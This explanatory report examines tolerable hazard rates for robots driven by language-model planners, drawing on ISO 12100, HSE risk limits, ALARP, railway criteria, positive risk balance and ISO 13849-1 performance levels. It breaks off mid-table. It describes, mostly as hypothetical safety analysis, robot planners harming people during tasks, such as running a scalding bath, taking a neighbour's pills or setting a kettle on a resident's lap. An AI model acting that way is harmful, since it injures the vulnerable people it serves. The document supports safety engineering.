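# Tolerable hazard rates for robots controlled by language models: safety standards, machinery law and product liability

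## How a language model controls a robot, and what can go wrong

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Many now also take in images, and engineers have begun to use them to control robots. A person tells the robot in ordinary words what they want, the model works out the steps, and motors carry them out. Unlike an older factory robot, which repeats one programmed movement, a robot with a language model can attempt a job that nobody programmed. This also means that nobody has checked in advance every plan the model may produce, and some small share of those plans will be dangerous.

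Safety engineers, machinery regulators, courts and insurers must decide how small that share has to be, and they do not all interpret the question the same way. Comparing their answers requires some knowledge of the machine.

### From an instruction to a moving arm

Google DeepMind told Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from Apptronik, to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the robot walking to a table, picking up the can, taking a few steps to the shelves and putting the can in its place.

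An instruction goes first to the language planner, which is either a language model or a model that also takes images and outputs actions. The planner uses the instruction and pictures from the robot's cameras to break the job into steps, such as going to the table, grasping the can, going to the shelf and letting go. A motion controller, which may be ordinary control software or a second learned model, turns each step into joint angles, speeds and forces, updating them many times a second. The motors move, and new pictures go back to the planner, which checks whether the step worked and chooses the next one.

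A well-designed machine also has a protective layer alongside this chain. This layer consists of hardware and software, separate from the planner, that carry out safety functions such as stopping when a person comes near. A typical example is a laser scanner that cuts power to the arm when someone steps into a marked zone, whatever plan the planner has produced.

A planner's output can look quite mundane. Rao (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics*, prints the prompt used to have a general-purpose Google model drive a small arm to set a fallen mug upright and put a napkin inside it. The prompt contains a short list of commands, including "grasp", "place" and "move until contact". Most of them take a position or a distance, and some take an angle or a speed. The model writes a line, the arm's software executes it, and a camera on the wrist sends back a new picture. The model also chooses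 how often to look, with two to four calls for a coarse job and eight to twenty for a delicate one. That choice affects safety because, on the coarse setting, the planner sees the table only a few times during the whole task, and a person can reach across it in between.

A vision-language-action model takes in pictures and words and outputs movements directly, without written commands. Google's newest, announced on 10 November, can control anything from a tabletop arm to a full humanoid (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). Skipping the written commands makes a plan harder to check before the robot acts. A person or another program can read "pour the kettle into the basin" and refuse it, but a stream of joint commands contains no such sentence, so a checker has to work from speed, force and position, which may all look normal.

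Many systems combine a planning model with a vision-language-action model. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes the planning model as a "high-level brain" that delegates movement to the vision-language-action model. It also reports that the planning model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes once the area is clear. This is useful, but it does not replace a separate protective layer, because a planner that misjudges the scene may also misjudge the need to stop.

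### Where these robots work in late 2026

Robots controlled by language models are used mostly in pilot projects. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, put the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million, but these are largely single-purpose machines that spray cars or assemble circuit boards and need no language model. They describe the more versatile AI robots as still "glitchy".

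Humanoids are the most visible new category, but estimates of their number vary. About 2,500 shipped in 2024, and Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. The market research firm Berg Insight expects 16,000, according to AZoRobotics' *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040* (2026). Berg Insight counts more than 100 companies developing full-size humanoids, most of them still at the research, prototype or pilot stage. The two forecasts for the current year differ fivefold, which suggests they may not cover the same machines. Neither separates out the robots that run on a language planner, so the number of those robots is unknown.

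In one of the better-documented pilots, Google DeepMind, Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz used Apollo 2 humanoids on working car production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robots picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. One model tracked the workflow and another moved the arms and hands. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), gives the success rate as 96% but says Google did not disclose the number or length of the trials.

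General-purpose models have overtaken specialised robotics models on some measures. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second in an index of robot control, ahead of every dedicated design. Across five benchmarks that the company follows, the best system of August 2026 achieved a success rate of at least 80% on a quarter of the tasks, and the best system of November did so on 43%. Despite this fast progress, more than half of the tasks remained below 80%, a success rate that would itself be unacceptable in a human carer. Playground adds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

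Setting up such a robot has become easy. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented a fast, cheap general model on 12 November that can drive a robot arm directly from a camera view and a goal in plain language. *Google Adds Gemini 4 Neon With Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 58 Score* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the model scored 58 on a test with a real six-axis arm and eight tabletop tasks, including pouring a drink. With Google's robotics plugin, a developer can connect a new arm to a laptop and have it ready for tasks in about ten minutes, which is less time than a proper safety assessment takes.

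### Three sources of danger

A robot arm can drop what it is holding when a part fails, such as a worn brake, a frayed cable or a broken sensor. These failures happen at random times, but engineers can estimate how often to expect them by running many copies of a part until they fail.

A design error is a mistake that people build into a robot before it leaves the factory. For example, the gripper may be strong enough to crush a hand, or the software may confuse centimetres with inches. Every copy of the robot has the same flaw, which appears whenever the same conditions occur. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the older tradition of robot safety to two concerns, random hardware failures and systematic software faults.

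A robot with a language planner can also do harm when every part works and the controller does exactly what the planner asked. Rachman and colleagues imagine a care home in which a resident asks for a bath, "nice and toasty". The robot might fill the tub to the right level without spilling, but make the water hot enough to scald an eighty-year-old's skin. If a resident asks for her pills, the robot might bring the right number of tablets but take them from the neighbour's cabinet. It might mop a corridor well, but do so just as a man with a walking frame sets out along it. A filter for harmful language would pass these instructions because nothing in them sounds harmful. Feng and colleagues make the general point that checks on the meaning of words cannot fully capture physical risk.

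Safety engineers call a failure systematic if it stems from design, specification or training rather than from random wear. The scalding bath fits that description because it came from training, but it differs from an ordinary design error. An ordinary design error recurs when someone repeats the conditions, and a programmer can usually find the faulty line and correct it. The planner might run a safe bath 99,999 times and then a scalding one after the same request, with no faulty line to find. Methods that suit the centimetres-and-inches mistake may therefore not suit the scalding bath.

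The boundary can be unclear in real cases too. In Semiconductor Engineering's *LLMs Add Safety Risks To Physical AI*, David Garrett of the chip company Synaptics recalls a chess-playing robot that broke a child's finger in 2022. The child had not moved his hand away before the arm moved. On that account, no part of the machine failed. Whether the fault lies with the move or with the designers, who let the arm move with a hand on the board, depends on what one thinks the designers should have foreseen.

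### Why the same request can produce different plans

At each step in writing its output, a language model computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. An unlikely pick early in a plan can change the rest of the plan. Developers can set the software to always pick the most probable word, which removes most of the variation, but tiny numerical differences between runs on a server can still change the pick when two words are almost equally probable.

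Random drawing is enough to make a language model give different outputs for the same prompt. Rajesh Velegalati, a security analyst at Keysight Technologies, told Semiconductor Engineering that "for the same prompt, I don't get exactly the same output", and attributed this to the AI still learning. That explanation is probably wrong for most products, because the model's internal numbers stay fixed between updates. Current models still give inconsistent answers. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test on scientific images with no robot involved, ran each of 161 tasks three times, and the best model was right all three times on 103 of them. It presumably never got some of the other 58 right, but the company also found that models which solve similar numbers of tasks at least once differ widely in how consistently they solve them.

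The wording of an instruction also changes the robot's plan. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report from October 2026, covers a simulated contest between four leading models. Asked to lift a pot, one model recognised it but gripped it awkwardly. After an added instruction to hold the pot by the handle, the robot lifted it steadily with both hands. A care-home resident is unlikely to think of adding that instruction. Noise and obstructions in the camera picture also lowered the scores of all four models. In a task with blocks and a box, the full system succeeded in all four layouts, but in only two once the testers removed the record of earlier moves. Four layouts is a small sample, but in the failures the robot picked up the block and then kept trying the same unsuccessful placement.

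When a manufacturer replaces the model, all the probabilities change at once, including those for requests that the old model handled well. Feng and colleagues describe fleets that share one model and receive new versions over the air. Replacements come quickly. Google released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026 and its successor in November. A planner's behaviour can also change without a new version. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduces a test in which each model practises a task five times with a simulated humanoid and carries forward only the notes and code it wrote for itself. The same model can therefore produce different plans if its notes differ.

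### Hazards, events and rates

A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a moving arm or a pan of hot water. Harm is the injury itself. A hazardous event is an occasion on which the robot exposes a person to harm, whether or not injury follows. If a robot fills a bathtub with scalding water, the tub is a hazard even while the bathroom is empty. The hazardous event occurs when a resident leans over to get in, even if she feels the steam and steps back. Risk combines how likely harm is with how severe it would be, so a frequent bruise and a rare death may carry comparable risk.

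The hazard rate is the expected number of hazardous events per robot-hour of operation. Robot safety standards use a different hourly figure, PFH, which measures dangerous failures of a safety function and does not cover the planner.

An invented fleet of 1,000 care-home robots illustrates these quantities. Each robot works 2,000 hours a year and makes 20 plans an hour. One hazardous event in 100 is fatal, and the average loss per hazardous event is $400,000. A real fleet could differ by a factor of ten in any of these numbers.

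The fleet runs for 1,000 × 2,000 = 2 million robot-hours a year and, at 20 plans per robot-hour, produces 40 million plans. If *p* is the share of plans that end in a hazardous event, the hazard rate is 20 × *p* per robot-hour, or an expected 40 million × *p* hazardous events a year across the fleet.

| Plans that end in a hazardous event | Hazard rate per robot-hour | Hazardous events a year | Deaths a year |
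|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻³ | 4,000 | 40 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 100 million | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.4 | 0.004 |

In this fleet, a planner that is unsafe once in 10,000 times would kill 40 people a year. If it were unsafe once in a million times, the fleet would still average one death every two and a half years and losses of $16 million a year, or $8 for every hour a robot works.

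The share *p* is much smaller than the share of plans that go wrong in some way. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. Most mistakes are harmless, such as putting a sock in the wrong drawer. Even a dangerous plan harms nobody if the protective layer stops the robot, a nurse steps in, or the room is empty. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is dangerous and one dangerous plan in 100 reaches a person. The fleet then produces 4,000 dangerous plans and 40 hazardous events a year, as in the middle row of the table. A manufacturer can halve the number of hazardous events by halving either the number of dangerous plans or the share of them that reaches a person.

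The error share also depends on whether errors are counted per movement or per plan. One plan may contain dozens of movements, so a robot that gets 1% of its movements wrong may get far more than 1% of its plans wrong.

These yearly figures are averages, and they hold whether or not the errors are independent. Independence does affect how much the number of events varies from year to year. If the errors were independent, a fleet averaging 40 events a year would have between 28 and 52 in most years. But the 1,000 robots share one planner, so a bad update could make all of them run the bath too hot on the same night. The fleet could then have 5 events in each of nine years and 355 in the tenth, which still averages 40 a year.

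## Tolerable risk: who sets the limit, and in what units

A fleet of care-home robots that averages 40 hazardous events a year can be judged safe or unsafe only against a chosen limit. The international standards for machinery require designers to reduce risk to a tolerable level but do not specify that level. Numerical limits come mainly from the regulators and operators of factories, railways and oil platforms, who express them in several different units.

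### A definition and a method, but no number

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, is a guide from two international standards bodies for the committees that draft safety standards. It defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" and tolerable risk as the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". A robot is safe under these definitions if people accept its remaining risk. The definitions do not specify whose acceptance counts, or how a manufacturer would find out.

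Guide 51 lists four things that can determine the tolerable level of risk: society's values, the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, the demands on the product, and factors such as suitability for purpose and cost-effectiveness. A designer cannot turn any of these into a frequency without further assumptions. The level also needs review whenever new technology makes a safer product affordable, so a risk that is tolerable in 2026 may not be in 2030. Committees must also consider vulnerable consumers, who are at greater risk because of age or physical or mental condition, among other things, and who include most residents of a care home.

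ISO 12100 is the basic standard for designing machines, including robots. Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012), a national edition identical to ISO's 2010 text, sets out the method. The designer describes what the machine is for and how people might misuse it, looks for hazards, estimates the risk of each one and decides whether to reduce it. The designer reduces risk in a fixed order: first designing out the hazard, then guarding against what remains, and finally warning people about any risk still left.

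For a robot that runs baths, the first choice is a mixing valve that cannot deliver water above a safe temperature, which removes the scald hazard by design. If the plumbing does not allow such a valve, the next choice is a sensor that shuts the tap when the water gets too hot. A notice telling staff to test the water comes last. ISO/IEC rank the measures this way because guards can fail, people can defeat them, and people may not follow instructions. The order suits a language planner well, because if the valve makes temperature mistakes harmless, nobody needs to know how often the planner makes them. But a robot that lifts people out of bed needs enough strength to hurt them, so designers cannot remove that hazard.

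ISO 12100 is vague about when a designer may stop reducing risk. It calls for "adequate risk reduction", which means at least what the law requires, taking the state of the art into account. The aim is the greatest practicable reduction, with safety ranked ahead of the machine's function, ease of use and cost. Standards Malaysia's edition states that many designers will have only enough data for a qualitative estimate of risk. It also warns against inferring low risk from a small number of accidents, and that warning applies when a manufacturer reports a pilot project without injuries. The disputed draft revision, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), adds a definition of tolerable risk but still sets no numerical limit.

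Leaving the number out is defensible because the same standard covers bread slicers and steel presses, and one figure would suit few of the machines it covers. But two manufacturers can follow the method in good faith and stop reducing risk at very different levels.

### Limits on a person's yearly risk of death

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, publishes numerical limits on the yearly risk of death. Its 2001 account of how it makes decisions, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, divides risk into three regions. For workers, a risk above 1 in 1,000 a year is unacceptable in all but exceptional groups. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. Below 1 in a million a year, the risk is "broadly acceptable" for both, and HSE would not usually ask for further action to reduce it. Risks in between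 are tolerable only if the people responsible have made them as low as reasonably practicable.

Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues report in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry uses these figures widely. HSE calls the figures guidelines and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries keep risks far below them. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers and 1 in 389,000 service-sector workers died at work. A robot that exposed a nurse to the workers' limit would put her at nearly 400 times the average service-sector risk for that year.

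The limit therefore depends mostly on the duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable, known as ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* bases its definition of the term on a 1949 judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a safety measure only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Spending £1 million to prevent five bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

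ALARP differs from an ordinary cost-benefit test, including the one used in negligence and design-defect law. Suppose the care-home planner causes a hazardous event once in a million plans, which gives the fleet 40 events and $16 million of losses a year. A sensor that halves the number of events saves $8 million a year, or $8,000 per robot. If the sensor costs $10,000 per robot per year, an ordinary cost-benefit test rejects it. Under ALARP the manufacturer would probably have to fit it, because a cost of $10,000 is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate to a benefit of $8,000. HSE gives no fixed multiplier, but it expects a greater disproportion to justify omitting a safety measure when the initial risk is larger.

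In most cases HSE inspectors compare the safeguards with established good practice instead of doing this arithmetic. A new technology may have no established practice of its own, in which case its owner has to follow whatever existing practice fits, ask what more could reduce the risk, and do it unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate. A manufacturer of robots with language planners is largely in that position.

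Railways in Germany have mainly used a different rule, minimum endogenous mortality, which starts from the lowest rate at which any age group dies from illness and other natural causes. *Comparison of Risk Criteria in Safety-Critical Industries* (Knochenhauer, Persson and colleagues, 2010) gives that rate as about 2×10⁻⁴ a year, for children aged 5 to 15 in well-developed countries. The rule assumes that a person lives among 20 technical systems and allows each to add a risk of death equal to 5% of that rate. The limit for each system is therefore 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year, or about 10⁻⁹ per hour over the year's 8,760 hours.

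The factor of 20 is little more than a convention, but basing the limit on children's death rate matters a great deal for a care home. HSE puts the background risk of death at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime. Five per cent of that is 5×10⁻⁴ a year, 50 times looser than the limit based on children, and a limit based on the death rate of people in their eighties would be looser still. Using children's death rate stops a manufacturer from arguing that the residents were likely to die soon anyway.

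Other risk criteria also use 10⁻⁵. Norwegian offshore operators have to set their own criteria, and Knochenhauer and colleagues report one that limits the risk to the most exposed outsider to 10⁻⁵ a year. HSE advises against most new housing near major chemical hazards where the yearly risk of death exceeds 10⁻⁵. These examples make 10⁻⁵ a reasonable starting point for a care-home robot, though nobody has adopted it for that purpose, and HSE applies different criteria to old people's homes because the residents are more vulnerable.

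### From a yearly limit to a hazard rate

These limits do not apply directly to a planner. *Risk Management Core* (2023), a paper on automated driving, says that some criteria count deaths a year, others count severe accidents a year, and others only require that the balance of risk improve. For aircraft, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour for failures that would prevent the aircraft from flying on and landing safely. Each such failure may kill hundreds of people, so the limit's similarity to the hourly railway figure means little. Developers of the most advanced AI models mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger safeguards, so a robot maker who buys a planner is unlikely to receive a hazard rate with it.

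A yearly limit on deaths converts to a tolerable hazard rate of *L* ÷ (*T* × *f*), where *L* is the limit in deaths per person per year, *T* is the number of hours a year that the person spends near a working robot, and *f* is the share of hazardous events that are fatal.

With a limit of 10⁻⁵ and 2,000 hours of exposure, the tolerable risk is 10⁻⁵ ÷ 2,000 = 5×10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. In the care-home fleet, one hazardous event in 100 is fatal, so the tolerable rate of hazardous events is 100 times higher, or 5×10⁻⁷ per hour. The whole fleet runs 2 million hours a year, so this rate allows one hazardous event a year and one death a century. At 20 plans an hour, it allows one hazardous event in 40 million plans, so a planner that causes one in a million exceeds the limit by a factor of 40.

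The calculation assumes that one person stays near each robot throughout its working hours and that every hazardous event involves that person. Changing one input at a time changes the result considerably.

| Assumption changed | Tolerable hazard rate per robot-hour | One hazardous event in | Hazardous events a year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (10⁻⁵ a year, 2,000 hours, 1 in 100 fatal) | 5×10⁻⁷ | 40 million plans | 1 |
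| Limit of 10⁻³ (HSE, workers) | 5×10⁻⁵ | 400,000 plans | 100 |
| Limit of 10⁻⁴ (HSE, public) | 5×10⁻⁶ | 4 million plans | 10 |
| Limit of 10⁻⁶ (HSE, broadly acceptable) | 5×10⁻⁸ | 400 million plans | 0.1 |
| 200 hours of exposure | 5×10⁻⁶ | 4 million plans | 10 |
| 8,760 hours of exposure | 1.1×10⁻⁷ | 175 million plans | 0.23 |
| 1 event in 10 fatal | 5×10⁻⁸ | 400 million plans | 0.1 |
| 1 event in 1,000 fatal | 5×10⁻⁶ | 4 million plans | 10 |

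The choice of limit alone changes the tolerable hazard rate by a factor of 1,000. A planner that causes one hazardous event in a million plans gives the person beside the robot a yearly risk of death of 4×10⁻⁴. That is below the limit for a nurse but four times the public limit applied here to a resident, although both may be in the same bathroom. It is also unclear which limit fits the resident, because HSE wrote the public limit for people who bear a risk in the wider interest of society, and a resident also benefits directly by being bathed.

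A limit on individual risk does not limit total deaths. If ten residents share a robot and each spends 200 hours a year with it, the limit allows a hazard rate ten times higher than if one resident spent 2,000 hours with it. Each person's risk stays within 10⁻⁵, but the fleet kills someone every ten years instead of every hundred. A manufacturer also cannot use short exposure to justify leaving off a standard safeguard, because HSE expects moving parts to be guarded however briefly the machine runs.

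The share of events that are fatal is probably the least certain input, because a fall that bruises a nurse can kill a frail resident. If one event in 10 were fatal, the tolerable rate would drop to 5×10⁻⁸. If one in 1,000 were fatal, the fleet could have ten events a year and still meet the limit, and most of those events might be burns and broken bones. HSE's figures cover only deaths, so a manufacturer would need a separate limit for serious injuries.

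The base case of 5×10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour is a usable target for the care-home fleet, but it depends on three inputs that a regulator could reasonably set ten times higher or lower.

### Comparing the robot with what it replaces

Other rules compare a new risk with one that people already accept instead of setting a number. French railways have used one called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". Knochenhauer and colleagues explain that under this rule, the overall risk of a new transport system must be no higher than that of any comparable system already in service. "Globally" means that the supplier can offset one risk against another. For example, a care robot could scald more people than its predecessor if it dropped fewer, provided the overall risk was no higher.

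van Veen (2014), in *Is it safe enough*, describes a related European method for changes to railways. A railway can show that a risk is acceptable by following codes of practice, by comparison with a similar system, or by estimating the risk explicitly. The method presumes that the existing railway is safe. For a robot with a language planner there is little established practice and hardly any similar machine with a long record, and an explicit estimate needs a hazard rate that may not exist yet. What remains is a comparison with the person who does the job now.

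This question arose earlier for self-driving cars, where the usual answer is positive risk balance. This typically means that the car should have a lower fatality rate than comparable human-driven cars, according to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020). *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) connects the idea with the German Ethics Commission's 2017 recommendations. EU and UN rules on automated vehicles also use human driving as the baseline, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), though it remains unclear how a manufacturer should deal with anything beyond net accident statistics.

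The comparison depends heavily on which human and which task are chosen. *Positive Trust Balance* mentions the option of comparing the car only with unimpaired drivers, and a robot could likewise be compared with a rested carer or with one at the end of a double shift. A robot that only delivers trays should not get credit for injuring fewer people than carers who also lift and bathe residents. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a method for cars that accounts for such differences. For each driving situation, the assessor multiplies how often it arises by the probability and severity of a crash, then adds up the results. A care home could do the same for bathing, lifting and medicine rounds, but it would need the human rate of harm for each task, and those figures are probably much poorer than road accident statistics.

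Positive risk balance can also be looser or stricter than a fixed limit. If human carers cause one death in 10 million hours of work, a robot that causes half as many is an improvement, but its rate of 5×10⁻⁸ deaths per hour is ten times the target. If carers cause one death in a billion hours, a robot that just meets the target causes five times as many deaths per hour as they do. Both carer rates are invented, and we can't tell which rule is stricter without the real one.

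### Is a robot safer than a carer safe enough?

Behind positive risk balance lies an argument that goes roughly as follows.

1. Residents need lifting, bathing and medicine, and whoever or whatever does this work will expose them to some risk.
2. Society accepts the risk that human carers create when they do it.
3. A robot doing the same work causes fewer deaths and injuries.
4. If people accept a risk from one source, they should accept a smaller risk of the same kind from another source that brings the same benefit.

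It follows that the robot is safe enough. This argument is strong, because rejecting the robot under these conditions means choosing more deaths.

Comparing the robot with a human carer leaves out other options, such as the same robot with a better protective layer. If $50 of hardware would halve the remaining harm, ALARP requires the hardware, even if the robot is already much safer than the carer. A manufacturer could reasonably object to delaying the robot for a two-year redesign, because residents would be left with the riskier human in the meantime. That objection doesn't hold for a part that a technician can fit next week.

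Society also probably does not accept the present risk in the sense the argument needs. Falls at night in an understaffed care home may be a problem that people have failed to fix rather than a risk they have accepted, and being slightly better than bad care is weak evidence that a robot is safe enough. A fairer baseline would be a competent carer with enough time.

There has been more criticism of the principle that a smaller risk must be acceptable if a larger one is. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that a vehicle is not acceptably safe just because it is safer overall than a human driver, and lists risk transfer, negligence, blame and equity among the complications.

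A robot in a care home could transfer risk from staff to residents. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), a study of caregivers' views, participants expected robots to spare staff back injuries and exhaustion but worried about malfunctions and loss of control. If they are right, residents would bear part of the new risk, and the manager who bought the robot may not have consulted them or their visitors. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that without a direct operator, it becomes unclear who counts as involved in the activity.

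An invented example shows how an average can hide this. Human carers cause 10 deaths a year among 100,000 residents, spread evenly, so everyone's risk is 1 in 10,000. Robots would cause 6, but 5 of them would be among the 10,000 residents with dementia, who do not step back when a robot's arm moves. Total deaths would fall by 40%, but the risk to residents with dementia would rise fivefold. HSE notes that society can object to a hazard with a low average risk if that risk falls unfairly on the elderly or other vulnerable groups.

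Residents do not choose which human carer is on shift either, which weakens the complaint about consent but does not protect the residents with dementia. Comparing the risks separately for each group would help protect them. In this example, it would rule out using robots for all residents, but it would also show that it is better for human carers to look after the residents with dementia and robots to look after the rest. One person in each group would then die each year, for a total of 2 deaths instead of 6.

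A robot may also make errors that a human carer would not, such as setting a full kettle on a resident's lap because the blanket looks like a tablecloth. If the robot causes fewer burns in total, it should not matter how odd they are, provided that the total is right. But people can protect themselves against familiar mistakes, for instance by testing the water when a tired carer may have run a bath too hot, and they have no such habits for the kettle. A strange error is also a sign that the tests missed a whole class of mistakes, which makes the measured rate less trustworthy. Both problems are good reasons to require a margin below the human rate until the fleet has a long record.

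Positive risk balance concerns what people ought to accept, which may differ from what they do accept. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) treats the safety of human drivers as only a first indication of acceptable risk, since wide acceptance would take a significantly higher level of safety. Even if that demand is irrational, Guide 51 defines tolerable risk by what society accepts, so under that definition a robot that people refuse to accept is not safe, whatever its accident rate. In regulating British gas safety, HSE took account of both what people accept and what they ought to accept. The public's yearly risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million in the late 1990s, already below the broadly acceptable level, but HSE still took firm enforcement action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks.

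A thousand robots with one planner can also make the same mistake in the same week, whereas human carers tend to make their mistakes one at a time. For accidents that kill many people at once, HSE regards the risk of 50 or more deaths in a single accident at a major industrial site as intolerable if the expected frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. A Norwegian offshore criterion for groups of outsiders, 1 in 100 × *N* for accidents that kill *N* or more, gives the same figure at 50 deaths. HSE based its criterion on the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames and warns that it may not suit very different risks, so it is only a rough test for robots.

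At the target of 5×10⁻⁷, the care-home fleet averages 0.01 deaths a year. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all these deaths came from faulty updates that kill 50 people each. Such an update would occur once in 5,000 years, exactly at the limit. A fleet of 10,000 robots with the same hazard rate would have one every 500 years, ten times too often, although each resident's risk would be the same. Either the tolerable hazard rate has to fall as the fleet grows, or the fleet needs a second limit on how many people one fault can affect. Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2018) found that the acceptable risk for automated vehicles also varies with their share of the vehicles on the road, as well as with the group of people concerned.

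The extreme case of 50 deaths is hard to believe for 1,000 robots, because it would take 5,000 hazardous events, or five per robot, before anyone switched the fleet off. With 100,000 robots, the same 5,000 events would be one for every 20 robots, which a bad update could cause in a day.

A shared planner also has the advantage that the manufacturer can correct every robot at once, while a bad habit among carers has to be corrected person by person. The manufacturer can also send each update to 100 robots first. If an update causes an event in one robot out of 20, this first release would produce about five events, probably none of them fatal, and the manufacturer could stop there. A limited release works only if staff report events in which nobody is hurt. It would also miss a fault that appears only under particular conditions, such as the first cold night of winter, when every resident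 asks for a hotter bath.

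## Dangerous failure rates in robot safety standards

Robot standards usually require a protective stop to meet PL d. This grade limits how often a safety function, such as stopping the arm when a person comes near, may fail dangerously. A target of 5×10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour falls within the numerical range for PL d, but PL d does not limit how often the planner makes a dangerous plan or how often anyone gets hurt.

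### Performance levels and how designers choose one

ISO's *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems* (2023), known as ISO 13849-1, and IEC 62061 cover the control systems that keep machines safe. IEC 62061 adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, to machinery. ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 both rate a safety function by its PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to protect anyone, for instance when a relay sticks closed and the arm keeps its power. A relay that sticks open stops the robot unnecessarily, but this failure does not count toward the PFH.

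ISO 13849-1 divides PFH into five performance levels, and the IEC standards use safety integrity levels (SILs). *Machine safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) compares the two scales.

| Performance level | PFH, from and to just under | Safety integrity level | One dangerous failure every |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | 1 to 11 years |
| PL b | 3×10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | 11 to 38 years |
| PL c | 10⁻⁶ to 3×10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 | 38 to 114 years |
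| PL d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| PL e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

IEC 61508 also has a SIL 4, which IEC 62061 leaves out. Lundteigen thinks this is probably because people work so closely with machines that their mistakes alone would introduce dangerous faults more often than SIL 4 allows.

ISO 13849-1 does not set a required performance level (PL) for any particular machine. If no standard for that type of machine sets one, the designer can use a risk graph based on three factors: how serious the injury would be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the harm. The level starts at PL a for a slight injury and PL c for a serious one. It rises by one step if exposure is frequent, and by another if people are unlikely to be able to avoid the harm. Frequent exposure means more than once every 15 minutes, according to *Empirical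 Evaluation of Reasoning LLMs in Machinery Functional Safety Risk Assessment* (2025).

If a care-home robot works beside people all day and its arm could cause a serious injury, the risk graph gives PL d for a nurse, who can usually step back, and PL e for a resident with a walking frame, who cannot. PL e requires a PFH ten times lower. ISO concedes that any method of this kind will give varying results because the criteria are subjective, and here the tenfold difference depends on one person's judgement of how fast the resident can move.

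IEC 62061 uses points instead of a graph. The designer scores exposure, the probability of the hazardous event and the chance of avoiding harm, then uses the total and the severity of the injury to look up the required SIL in a table. A planner's error rate could affect only the probability score, which ranges from 1 to 5. For the resident, exposure and avoidance score 5 each, so the total lies between 11 and 15. If the injury could be fatal, the required SIL is 3 for every total in that range, regardless of the planner's error rate.

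The rule makes sense for a poor planner, because once the stop has failed unnoticed, the next dangerous plan will get through, and a poor planner will soon produce one. For a very good planner, the rule requires a more reliable stop than necessary. In both cases, an engineer can set the required level of the stop without knowing anything about the planner.

### The PFH of a protective stop

Lundteigen works through the example of a safety stop for a circular saw. A switch detects when the operator opens the door, and either of two contactors (heavy-duty relays) can then cut the power to the blade. The same arrangement could stop a robot arm when someone opens the gate around it.

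One in ten contactors of this type has failed dangerously after 2 million operations. If the operator opens the door once a minute for 16 hours every day, a contactor operates 350,400 times a year and reaches 2 million operations in 5.7 years. One failure among ten contactors in 5.7 years is roughly one failure per 57 contactor-years. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives a dangerous failure rate of 2.0×10⁻⁶ per hour. The switch lasts for ten times as many operations, so its rate is 2.0×10⁻⁷ per hour.

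Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the system detects by testing itself. Detecting a failure stops the machine, so only undetected failures count. The rate of undetected dangerous failures is 5.0×10⁻⁷ for a contactor with 75% coverage and 8.0×10⁻⁸ for a switch with 60% coverage.

Either contactor can cut the power, so the blade keeps turning only if both fail. Lundteigen assumes that 10% of contactor failures have a cause that disables both at once, such as overheating in a shared cabinet. The other 90% are independent and keep the blade turning only if both contactors fail between one yearly inspection and the next.

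| How the stop fails | Calculation | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
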